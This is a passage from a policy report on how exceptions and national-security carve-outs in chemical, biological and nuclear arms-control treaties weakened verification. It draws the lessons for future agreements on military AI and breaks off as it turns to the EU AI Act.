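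Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, argued that the decision contradicts the CWC and fails to specify which chemicals it covers. According to the Russian state news agency TASS, he said there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them used in farming and medicine. This objection is weak because the decision concerns aerosols for law enforcement and leaves other permitted purposes untouched. Chemists could also have evaded a list of named drugs by making a slightly different drug. Shulgin's prediction that the decision would have no practical consequences is harder to dismiss, because the decision created no new inspections or duty to declare stocks.

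It also left gaps in the rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Bradford University wanted the rule to cover both other means of delivery, such as darts, and chemicals that act on other body systems. The members instead asked their scientific advisers to keep the subject under review.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The CWC lets police use tear gas under its law-enforcement exception, but in Article I(5) each member undertakes "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". One reason for the ban is that soldiers attacked with tear gas cannot quickly tell it from a deadlier chemical and may retaliate as if it were one.

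The CWC does not define "method of warfare", and the United States interprets the term to allow some uses of riot-control agents in war. An executive order of 1975 lets the president approve them for defensive purposes that save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners or driving off attackers who use civilians as a screen. The Senate insisted on keeping the order when it approved the treaty in 1997. The United States argues that tear gas may spare people whom soldiers would otherwise shoot. Critics reply that an army that carries tear gas for rescues will be tempted to use it in attacks.

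The reported use in Ukraine falls outside even the American reading. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's Executive Council in March that Russian drones drop gas munitions to force soldiers out of their shelters and into the open, where they are exposed to ordinary weapons. In *Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict*, a statement to the OPCW's annual conference, Crowley, Dando and Jordt (2024) noted that governments, news media and civil society groups had reported repeated use since February 2022.

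The OPCW sent technical teams at Ukraine's request and published three reports. In November 2024, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found CS, the common form of tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. In February 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported similar findings about grenades from dugouts. That report followed a request about three incidents in October 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

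The third case shows how much work it takes to establish one use. On 28 February 2025, a border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted the video signal of an approaching drone and recognised the power lines crossing the Dnieper. The head of his post fired at the drone from about 30 metres, and it crashed and caught fire. Guards putting out the flames saw two grenades beside it. For its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), the OPCW interviewed six people, checked the dates and locations stored in the video files and examined the guards' phone messages. Laboratories found CS or related compounds in the grenades and in the soil and plants next to them, and traces on the drone's frame.

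These reports are strong evidence of what the chemical was. They are weaker evidence of how it got there because Ukraine collected the samples itself, although the OPCW judged that Ukraine's methods met international standards. The three reports cover only five incidents, whereas Ukraine counts about 14,000 since 2022. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) points out that the OPCW itself has not attributed the attacks.

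On 17 November 2026, Ukraine released its own investigation of the earliest incident. Investigators concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a CS grenade on a border-guard post near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, relying partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. It was the first investigation to link the use of CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Two days later, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered the use of CS grenades and that his troops dropped at least seven on border guards over about four months.

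Russia disputes the facts and has not argued that the CWC allows such attacks. Its envoy said the Ukrainian report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and says it regularly gives the OPCW data on this (RIA Novosti, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*, 2026). The denials are hard to reconcile with a statement by the British armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, who cited Russia's "public admission" of using riot-control agents on the battlefield (UK Defence Journal, *UK addresses Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine*).

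On 25 November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using chemical agents as weapons and asked for those responsible to be identified "through the mechanisms of the OPCW" (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*). The OPCW has had a team that identifies perpetrators since 2018, but the team's mandate covers only Syria, and some OPCW member states reject even that.

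The legal line has therefore held up better than its enforcement. The type-and-quantity test gives little warning of a violation because any country with riot police has a reason to own tear gas, so the evidence appears only when somebody uses it in combat. An AI rule that let police use a crowd-tracking program but barred an army from using it to select targets would face the same difficulty, since possessing the program would prove very little.

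### The Soviet programme behind civilian cover

The Biological Weapons Convention has no law-enforcement exception, but it allows biological agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union joined the treaty when it took effect in 1975, while building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s, ran much of the programme. Officially, it developed vaccines and medicines for civilians. It did make these, which gave it a legitimate reason to buy fermenters and employ microbiologists.

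Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, described a plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months if Moscow ordered it. When American and British experts visited several Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, their hosts maintained that the work was defensive.

The Soviet programme developed weapons and produced agents in amounts that no vaccine maker could need, so it broke the BWC on any fair reading of "types and in quantities". The Soviet government hid the work because it could not have defended it. A lawyer could still argue that spare capacity alone is not a weapon, since the BWC, unlike the CWC, does not define a forbidden production facility, and a fermenter can be used to make vaccines as well as weapons.

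In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that was downwind of the laboratory on one particular day. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

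States responded in 1986 by agreeing to exchange information about high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks, and in 1991 they added declarations of biodefence programmes. These exchanges depend on what each government chooses to report, and many governments have sent nothing. A later attempt to add inspections failed.

The BWC also has no numerical limit like the CWC's one-tonne ceiling. Such a limit would be less useful for germs than for chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a vial of bacteria into a large quantity within weeks.

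### American work on copies of weapons

On 4 September 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed in *The New York Times* that the United States had been building parts of a biological arsenal to study them. Their report described projects under three agencies.

The CIA's project, Clear Vision, built and tested a copy of a small Soviet bomb for spreading germs. The agency worried that such bombs might be for sale and wanted to know how well they worked. A Pentagon agency ran Project Bacchus, in which a team bought ordinary commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert to find out whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed. The team made only harmless bacteria. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described in a journal, to check whether the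 American vaccine protected against it.

The United States had established a legal basis for such projects in 1969, when President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons. He limited the programme to defensive research, but his directive allowed study of the offensive aspects of germs when this was necessary to decide what defences the country needed. Officials defended the projects along these lines in 2001. Nobody can test a vaccine against a new strain without having the strain, and the amounts involved were small.

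This is a good defence of the anthrax plan under the BWC's clause on agents. Bacchus is also fairly easy to defend, since it used harmless microbes. The bomb is harder to defend, because Article I's separate ban on weapons and means of delivery has no protective exception, and the Soviet bomb was plainly designed for hostile use.

Supporters could answer that the CIA's copy was designed for measurement and lacked parts that a working weapon would need. Some government lawyers accepted an argument like this, while others thought the project went beyond what was permitted. But every country could say the same of its own copies. If American intelligence had found a secret germ factory and a test bomb in Iran, it would hardly have trusted a claim that they were for defense.

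The United States made matters worse by leaving the projects out of its annual declarations to other BWC members, so they had no chance to ask questions. Governments understandably keep such work secret, because a published study of weak defences would help an attacker. But a protective purpose that no outsider can check is close to a self-judging exception, in which the state claiming it also decides whether it applies.

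Even a small stock sincerely kept for permitted purposes carries a risk. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. But he died before trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

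The members never settled whether building a threat to study it counts as defence. The United States responded mainly by having its own lawyers and officials review projects for compliance. The CWC is a better model. Any protective purposes it permits must be "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons", and it backs this wording with limits and inspections for Schedule 1 agents.

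The same problem could arise with AI if a defence ministry trained a program to direct a drone swarm as a test of its air defences. Even if the test were genuine, the ministry could copy the program onto its own drones the next day.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The nuclear case had the most physical evidence, but distinguishing between purposes was least useful there. In the 1960s, engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. The American programme, Plowshare, carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973, and the Soviet Union had set off more than 100 such explosions by 1988. The peaceful purpose was sometimes real. In 1966, one Soviet explosion sealed a gas well in Uzbekistan that had been burning for almost three years.

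Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 reflects these hopes. It promises members without nuclear weapons the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions", at a low charge and under international observation. But Article II forbids those members to acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose, so they could own no nuclear explosive even if they asked a nuclear power to blast a canal for them.

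India had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 18 May 1974, it exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion" with possible uses in mining and earth-moving. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes.

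Neither promise defined "peaceful". India could point out that both superpowers were carrying out explosions they called peaceful, and that the NPT recognised the benefits of such explosions. Canada and the United States replied that a peaceful explosive is physically a bomb, as both had told India before the test. In 1971, the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian material for an explosion. Gandhi did not accept his reading of the agreement.

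Canada and the United States had the stronger technical case, because an observer at Pokhran could measure the size of the explosion but could not determine with any instrument whether its makers wanted the device for quarrying or as a weapon. In 1997, Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientific work, acknowledged that the device had been a bomb. India tested declared weapons the following year.

Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 1978 guidelines required buyers to promise not to use supplies for any nuclear explosive device. That wording closed the gap in the old contracts by removing the word that had caused the dispute.

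The superpowers first tried limiting the size of their own explosions. A 1974 treaty capped their weapon tests at 150 kilotons, and a companion treaty in 1976 applied the same cap to each peaceful explosion. Because the caps matched, neither side could evade the limit by relabelling a large weapon test as construction work. A group of peaceful explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could identify and measure each one.

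Argentina and Brazil went further in 1991. Both had long claimed a right to peaceful explosions, but in a joint agreement they gave it up for as long as nobody could technically distinguish a peaceful explosive from a military one. The drafting is unusually honest because it states what would have to change before the exception could return.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted the simplest rule. Under Article I, members undertake not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The last four words extend the ban to explosions for any purpose. During the negotiations, China sought an exception for peaceful explosions, but late in the talks it gave up this demand in return for a clause on future reviews. Any member may ask a review conference to consider permitting such explosions, but the conference must agree by consensus, and an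 amendment must rule out any military benefit. In 2000, the members of the NPT agreed to interpret that treaty's Article V in light of the test ban.

The treaty is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country that openly tested nuclear weapons between 1999 and 2024. Political pressure and computer simulation help explain this restraint, so it cannot be attributed to the treaty's wording alone.

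Dropping the distinction by purpose did not end every argument, either. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and the nuclear powers still carry out experiments that they say produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to that standard. But this dispute is about a physical event, so better instruments might help settle it.

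### Which limits worked

The exceptions differ in how much they left for a government to decide and in whether an outsider could measure anything.

| Exception or rule | Main weakness in the wording | Limit on amount | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement (CWC) | No list of suitable chemicals or methods | No number | 2021 decision on aerosols |
| Tear gas (CWC) | "Method of warfare" has no definition | No number | None to the text |
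| Protection against chemical weapons (CWC) | Fairly narrow | One tonne of Schedule 1 agents in all, with lower limits by site | Not needed so far |
| Protection against disease weapons (BWC) | "Protective" has no definition | "Quantities" without a number | Voluntary declarations |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | No physical difference from a weapon test | 150 kilotons each, for the superpowers only | Ban on every nuclear explosion |

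Vague wording did the most damage where a government could keep the facts secret. Other governments didn't know about the CIA's bomb, and neither did the public, so nobody outside the American government could judge whether it was protective. The facts about Moscow became public within days, but the members still needed two decades to agree on what the words meant. A drafter could shorten such delays by stating in advance which uses do not count as law enforcement or protection, and by letting a majority decide disputed cases.

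A numerical limit helps when the amount is a fair measure of danger, as it is for nerve agents. It works poorly for tear gas, which police need in bulk, and for bacteria and software, because bacteria multiply and software is easily copied.

Banning every nuclear explosion worked better than sorting them by purpose for three reasons that seldom occur together. Peaceful explosions were physically identical to military ones, few people would miss them, and seismometers could detect a large explosion whatever its purpose. Many people would miss the peaceful uses of chemicals and of most AI. A ban on phosgene would shut down much of the plastics industry. A treaty that banned all image recognition to stop targeting software would also deprive farmers of weeding robots and hospitals of the software in their scanners, and no government would sign it.

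A flat ban might still suit a few functions. Software that can order a nuclear launch without a human decision has no civilian use to protect, so a treaty could forbid it regardless of purpose. Violations would still be hard to detect, because changes to a launch system's code can't be picked up remotely as nuclear tests can with seismometers. The armed forces would have to let someone inspect the code.

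## How did national-security carve-outs weaken inspection?

The exceptions for police work, biodefence and peaceful nuclear explosions all affected what counted as a weapon. Governments have also written national-security carve-outs that let a state withhold an activity, a site or a piece of evidence from inspectors. The treaty still binds the state, but other members lose a way to check whether it complies.

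The damage from a national-security carve-out is hard to measure because nobody outside the government knows what an inspector would have found. It is visible in a few cases, mainly where other countries copied the clause, but many of the other complaints are predictions.

### Uranium for submarines

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans members without nuclear weapons from acquiring nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear energy for other military purposes, such as powering warships. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the material in these countries' "peaceful nuclear activities". Fuel for a warship's reactor falls outside that category even though the treaty permits its use, so the inspection rules needed a provision for it.

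That provision is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for the safeguards agreements, or inspection agreements, that these countries sign. It lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military activity that the NPT does not ban. The procedure has four steps:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that nobody will turn the material into a nuclear explosive while safeguards are off.
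2. The two sides make an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA must agree to each arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

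Paragraph 14 therefore keeps only part of a type-and-quantity test. The state reports the type and quantity, but inspectors cannot compare them with what the activity needs. Suppose a navy withdraws 300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium for a submarine reactor. That is enough for about eleven bombs, since the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one. If the reactor needed only 250 kilograms, inspectors could not tell, because they would see only the declared total. They might notice a shortfall when the spent fuel came back, perhaps 30 years later, but only if they knew how the reactor had run and could work out how much uranium should be left.

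No state has yet completed the procedure. Canada planned a fleet of nuclear-powered submarines in 1987 but cancelled it two years later. Australia may be the first to finish. It plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States.

Critics object mainly to the fuel. A panel discussion record that the IAEA circulated in 2025 describes the plan as a large transfer of weapon-grade uranium from nuclear-armed states to a country without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards. China has repeatedly put the subject on the agenda of the IAEA's Board of Governors. Britain replied for the three partners in a foreign ministry (FCDO) statement, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It argued that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors, and that the treaty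 permits transfers at any enrichment level if they are not for weapons and respect safeguards obligations.

The partners have the stronger argument about the text, since paragraph 14 would have little purpose if it did not cover submarines. Their assurances about inspection are harder to judge. In June, Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna told the board that the IAEA would be able to confirm that Australia had diverted no declared material, misused no declared facility and hidden no nuclear activity (*Agenda item 11*, 2026). That assurance goes well beyond what paragraph 14 requires. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it is due to receive the reactors as sealed units, which would make diversion difficult.

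But outsiders cannot check whether the arrangement will do all this, because Australia and the IAEA are negotiating it in confidence and had not finished by September 2026. In June they were still discussing basic matters, including how to divide the sites into areas for accounting. Once they agree, the arrangement will go to the board for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the board must approve it.

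Brazil is negotiating on a different legal basis. In December 2021 it told the IAEA it wanted "special procedures" for submarine fuel (IAEA, 2024). These procedures fall under Article 13 of an agreement that also includes Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency. Brazil (2026) told the NPT review conference in May that its submarine would use low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb without further enrichment, and that the programme "does not pose proliferation risk". That claim is too strong, because Brazil enriches uranium itself. Still, a diverted load of its fuel would be much less useful to a bomb-maker than the same weight of Australia's.

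InDepthNews also warned about the precedent, expecting the Australian and Brazilian arrangements to influence later applicants, possibly including Japan and South Korea. South Korea announced a programme in May 2026, with a first launch planned for the mid-2030s. It has American consent to use uranium enriched to below 20%, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, welcomed South Korea's promise to work closely with inspectors.

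More countries want naval reactors, as the critics expected. But South Korea has its own reasons for wanting them, and nobody has shown that any country diverted material through paragraph 14, although the wording leaves that possibility open.

A similar procedure would be weaker for AI. Uranium in a reactor core cannot also be in a bomb, but a defence ministry could return a model to inspection and keep a copy it had adapted for military use.

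### An exclusion for a nuclear power

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the activities it declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

The American version, which took effect in January 2009, contains an exclusion that the model lacks. Under the exclusion, that version does not apply where inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to related locations and information. The United States decides when the exclusion applies. It may also use managed access, in which the host lets inspectors in but hides sensitive things, for example by covering equipment or switching off screens.

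The exclusion has done little direct harm to verification. The NPT recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspections there could never have shown that it had no nuclear weapons. American governments accepted the protocol largely to set an example, by showing that their own nuclear industry would carry burdens like those they wanted other countries to accept. The exclusion makes that example less persuasive. Brazil, which has not adopted an Additional Protocol, told the 2026 conference that such protocols are voluntary and that nobody may make them a condition for using treaty rights. It did not mention the American exclusion, though, and had resisted the protocol long before 2009.

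### A president's power to refuse

The CWC gives no member a right to keep chemical weapons, so the United States could not justify special treatment there in the same way. The United States had also been the main advocate of strict inspection. In 1984, when arms-control agreements relied on satellites and spies, Vice President George Bush travelled to Geneva to propose inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal.

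The CWC's negotiators adopted much of that proposal as the challenge inspection. Any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If it keeps inspectors away from something, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means.

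In October 1998, Congress passed the law that implements the CWC. Section 307 allows the president to deny an inspection of any American facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". He does not have to show that the threat is likely or offer the inspectors anything instead.

Amy Smithson, an American chemical weapons specialist, had warned against this while Congress was still debating it. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998), she wrote that a power to refuse inspections directly contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections. She also pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had already accepted the treaty's protections for secrets.

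*Still Rudderless* (Smithson, 1999) reports that some Clinton administration officials defended the clause as standard wording that would protect the country against frivolous requests, while others said it was harmless because no president would use it. The first defence is weak, because the Executive Council can already stop a frivolous request. The second has held up better as a prediction, since no president is known to have used section 307. But a clause that nobody intends to use brings little benefit, and Senator Pete Domenici argued that this one merely invited other countries to write their own.

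The same law also requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner withholds consent. A judge must find probable cause after seeing the evidence that the accusing country supplied, so the requirement could block an inspection if that evidence is thin or secret. But the warrant requirement is easier to defend than section 307, which lets the president keep inspectors out without persuading anyone, because the treaty allows for constitutional limits on searches and the government has to persuade an independent judge to let the inspectors in.

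### Samples and percentages

The law also prohibits sending samples abroad for analysis. OPCW inspectors carry equipment to test chemicals on site, so they seldom need an outside laboratory. They are most likely to need one when a result is disputed or a substance is unfamiliar.

The ban therefore weakens the part of the CWC that covers unlisted chemicals. The inspectors' equipment identifies a sample by comparing it with a database, which was incomplete even for listed chemicals when Smithson wrote. The equipment might not recognise a new nerve agent, and only a fuller analysis could then identify it.

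American officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory to the OPCW so that inspectors could analyze samples inside the United States. Smithson objected that the OPCW had not accredited the laboratory, and that the many governments that had already insisted on simpler equipment would probably refuse to approve it. She added that other governments would have reason to distrust an American analysis of an American sample, just as Washington would be unlikely to accept a suspected cheat's tests on its own chemicals.

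The third exemption affected routine inspections. Companies must declare plants that handle large amounts of Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on a 30% concentration threshold for counting mixtures, but Congress set it at 80%.

Suppose a factory makes a cleaning product that is half triethanolamine, a common detergent ingredient that can also be used to make a mustard agent. The triethanolamine counts towards the amount the factory must declare if the threshold is 30%, but not if it is 80%. A higher threshold therefore means fewer declared plants and fewer places for inspectors to visit. CWC members formally adopted 30% in 2000, well below the 80% in American law.

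Smithson found no sign that the chemical industry had asked for these exemptions. The industry had helped design the treaty's reporting and inspection duties and had called them reasonable, so Congress was protecting companies from duties they had already accepted.

### Which countries followed

In 1999, Smithson reported that two countries had told José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, that they would copy the ban on exporting samples. Arms-control analyst Jonathan Tucker wrote in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) that India and Russia had begun copying some of the American exemptions. India's law is the clearest evidence. Section 4 of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* gives the government a power of refusal, and section 19, reproduced in Tilak Marg's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, keeps samples in India.

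| | United States, 1998 | India, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse an inspection | The president | The central government |
| Sites covered | Any facility | Chemical weapons production facilities |
| Grounds | A possible threat to national security | National security or economic interests |
| Samples | No analysis abroad | No analysis abroad |

India's power to refuse inspections covers fewer sites than the American one, but those sites are among the most important to the treaty. India can also refuse on the ground of economic interests, which could cover almost any inspection that costs a company money. The act took effect in July 2005. It gives no reasons, but the resemblance and the timing strongly suggest that India copied the American provision.

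There is less evidence that the copied clauses have obstructed inspectors. India finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under OPCW supervision in 2009, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in 2023. Neither country is publicly known to have refused an inspection under these laws. Tucker worried that a country such as Iran might cite the American example to justify refusing inspectors, and that the United States could not credibly object, but this has not happened.

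American behaviour during ordinary inspections had more immediate effects. At chemical weapons depots, officials allowed inspectors to tag only three munitions in each storage building, even where the building held two kinds of agent. They also refused to let inspectors weigh the large containers of agent, citing health and safety. Smithson's sources said the real reason was embarrassment. The declared amounts assumed full containers, but some were not full, so weighing them would have exposed errors in the American declaration.

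Russia and South Korea then repeated the American arguments for limiting tags and samples almost word for word, and India objected to weighing equipment. Smithson relied heavily on anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot check every detail. If her account is right, secrecy protected officials from awkward questions about paperwork, and other governments learned from the American example within two years.

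Delay did even more damage. The United States did not declare its chemical industry until May 2000, three years late, partly because Congress took so long to pass the law. Until then, inspectors could not make routine visits to American chemical companies, so European plants received most of the inspections. According to Tucker, European governments refused in 1999 to accept any more until the United States complied. The long political fight over the law contributed to that dispute, but the exemptions themselves did not cause it.

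Like American officials, Germany, France and Japan wanted tighter limits on inspection. They pushed for a rule that let host governments photocopy inspectors' notebooks. The OPCW's lawyers advised that the treaty protected the notebooks without exception, but the Executive Council ignored this advice. An inspector who knows that the host will read every page may hesitate to write down a suspicion, especially since governments can bar individual inspectors without giving a reason.

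### The inspection that nobody requests

Tucker noted in 2001 that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the CWC's first four years. As far as the public record shows, none has done so since. Members did not request one over the Novichok attack in Salisbury or the use of tear gas in Ukraine. In both cases, the attacked country invited OPCW teams instead.

The United States never asked for an inspection in Iran, although in Tucker's time American intelligence officials were telling Congress that Iran still had several thousand tonnes of chemical agent. Other explanations fit the evidence better than section 307. Tucker thought that the United States might have been unwilling to reveal its intelligence, or afraid that Iran would demand an inspection in return. Section 307 may have added to the problem, because Iran could have cited it when refusing. Tucker suggested that the new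 president, George W. Bush, promise not to use the power, so that the United States could challenge another country without facing that reply.

China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia also tried to make challenges harder by reinterpreting the treaty. They argued that a member had to exhaust every form of consultation before making one. Under the treaty, consultation is an optional alternative to a challenge, but an accused country could use the argument to gain time.

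Tucker feared that each year without a challenge inspection would make the first one more politically charged and lead people to expect more proof. After almost 30 years, this seems right. A country that requested one today would be the first member to do so, and it would be badly embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

### The germ-weapons protocol

Secrecy played a larger part in the BWC, which had no inspections. From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have created some. The chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a complete draft of about 200 pages in spring 2001. Governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new inspectorate would have visited some of these sites at random, and members could have asked it to investigate a suspected violation.

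On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no amount of redrafting would change this. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* attributes the rejection to concerns about proprietary information, but that was only one of the stated reasons.

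Mahley's first objection had some technical merit. A laboratory can clean a fermenter before visitors arrive and regrow its bacteria after they leave. Inspectors who find a vaccine plant making vaccine learn little about what it did last month. Supporters of the protocol hoped visits would make lying riskier, though they did not expect visits to prove innocence. A cheat would have to keep its records, staff and equipment consistent with a false story.

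His concern about secrets is harder to assess. The draft included managed access, as the CWC does, and inspectors were by then visiting American chemical plants. But a swab from a fermenter could reveal the genetic sequence of a strain that a company had spent years developing, and an inspection of a biodefence laboratory might show which germs the country could not yet defend against. These risks would have been a better reason to limit sampling than to refuse further negotiation.

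Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the press revealed secret American biodefence projects that copied parts of germ weapons. Critics suspected that the government had rejected the protocol to protect such work. The timing is consistent with that motive but does not prove it. Several other countries, including China and Iran, had their own objections to the draft.

The negotiations never recovered. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the BWC's members suspended their review conference for a year. In December 2022 they set up a new working group to address compliance and verification, among other subjects. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system. Neither initiative has led to binding inspections, and as of late 2026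 the treaty still has no inspectorate. Its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

The rejection clearly ended the BWC's best chance of inspections for 25 years. Nobody knows whether those inspections would have caught a violator, or whether enough of the countries that worried the United States would have joined.

### When a state judges its own excuse

Section 307 is a self-judging clause, meaning that the president alone decides when it applies. But it is domestic law, and a state cannot use its own legislation to justify breaking a treaty. A president who invoked it to refuse a challenge inspection would therefore probably be complying with US law but violating the CWC.

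A self-judging clause in the treaty itself is a bigger problem, because the state can say it is only using a right the other members gave it. For example, Article XXI of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations.

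Governments argued for decades about whether anyone could review such a claim. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel gave the first full answer in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. From 2016, Russia had restricted lorries and trains carrying Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Citing Article XXI, it argued that the panel had no power to examine its reasons. The United States, though not a party to the dispute, also argued that only the state concerned could judge its security needs.

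The panel disagreed. It found that the words "which it considers" do not cover the whole article, and it divided the clause into parts:

- The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or emergency, and whether the state acted during it. A political or economic quarrel is not enough.
- The state chooses which security interests are essential, but it must do so in good faith and describe them clearly enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
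- The state judges whether its action is necessary, but the action must have at least a plausible connection with the interests it named.

Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine had become an emergency by 2014 and the restrictions were plausibly connected with border security. Russia had explained very little, but the panel accepted that because the situation was so close to war. The ruling therefore put a limit on self-judging clauses, but not a very demanding one.

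A later case showed that a state could fail even this test. In 2020, a WTO panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, and it accepted measures that stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the refusal to prosecute a pirate service that copied the broadcaster's sports channels.

Even when a panel rejects a security claim, the ruling can be hard to enforce. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium came under the security exception, because they found no emergency of the kind it requires. The United States said the rulings would not lead it to remove the tariffs. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges because the United States had blocked their appointment. Members of the CWC would have even less to rely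 on, because a dispute under that treaty goes to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree.

That court has dealt with a case closer to inspection, in which one state withheld evidence from another. Djibouti had asked France for an investigation file on the death of a French judge, Bernard Borrel. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse such a request if it considered that handing over evidence would harm its security or other essential interests. In 2008 the court held that France could refuse because the file contained intelligence documents. But it also found that France had broken a separate duty to give reasons, because its letter of refusal gave none.

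A duty to give reasons for refusing inspectors would be useful in an AI agreement. A defence ministry could still refuse to show them the code of a targeting program, but it would have to name the interest at stake and offer other evidence of what the program did. A tribunal could then judge, without seeing the code, whether the refusal was plausible.

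## What do today's AI laws and agreements leave out for the military?

Most AI laws and agreements exempt military AI from their rules, so an inspector would have no rules to enforce. Section 307 and the submarine-fuel clause were narrower exemptions, which let a state keep inspectors away from some things but still required it to obey the treaty.

The EU exempts AI by its purpose, the Council of Europe exempts defence as a subject, and South Korea lets its government specify what is exempt. These differences in wording matter most for software that moves between an army and a police force.

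### The European clause, phrase by phrase

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring. Makers and users of "high-risk" systems, which include many that identify people from a distance or screen job applicants, must manage risks, check training data, keep records and arrange human oversight.

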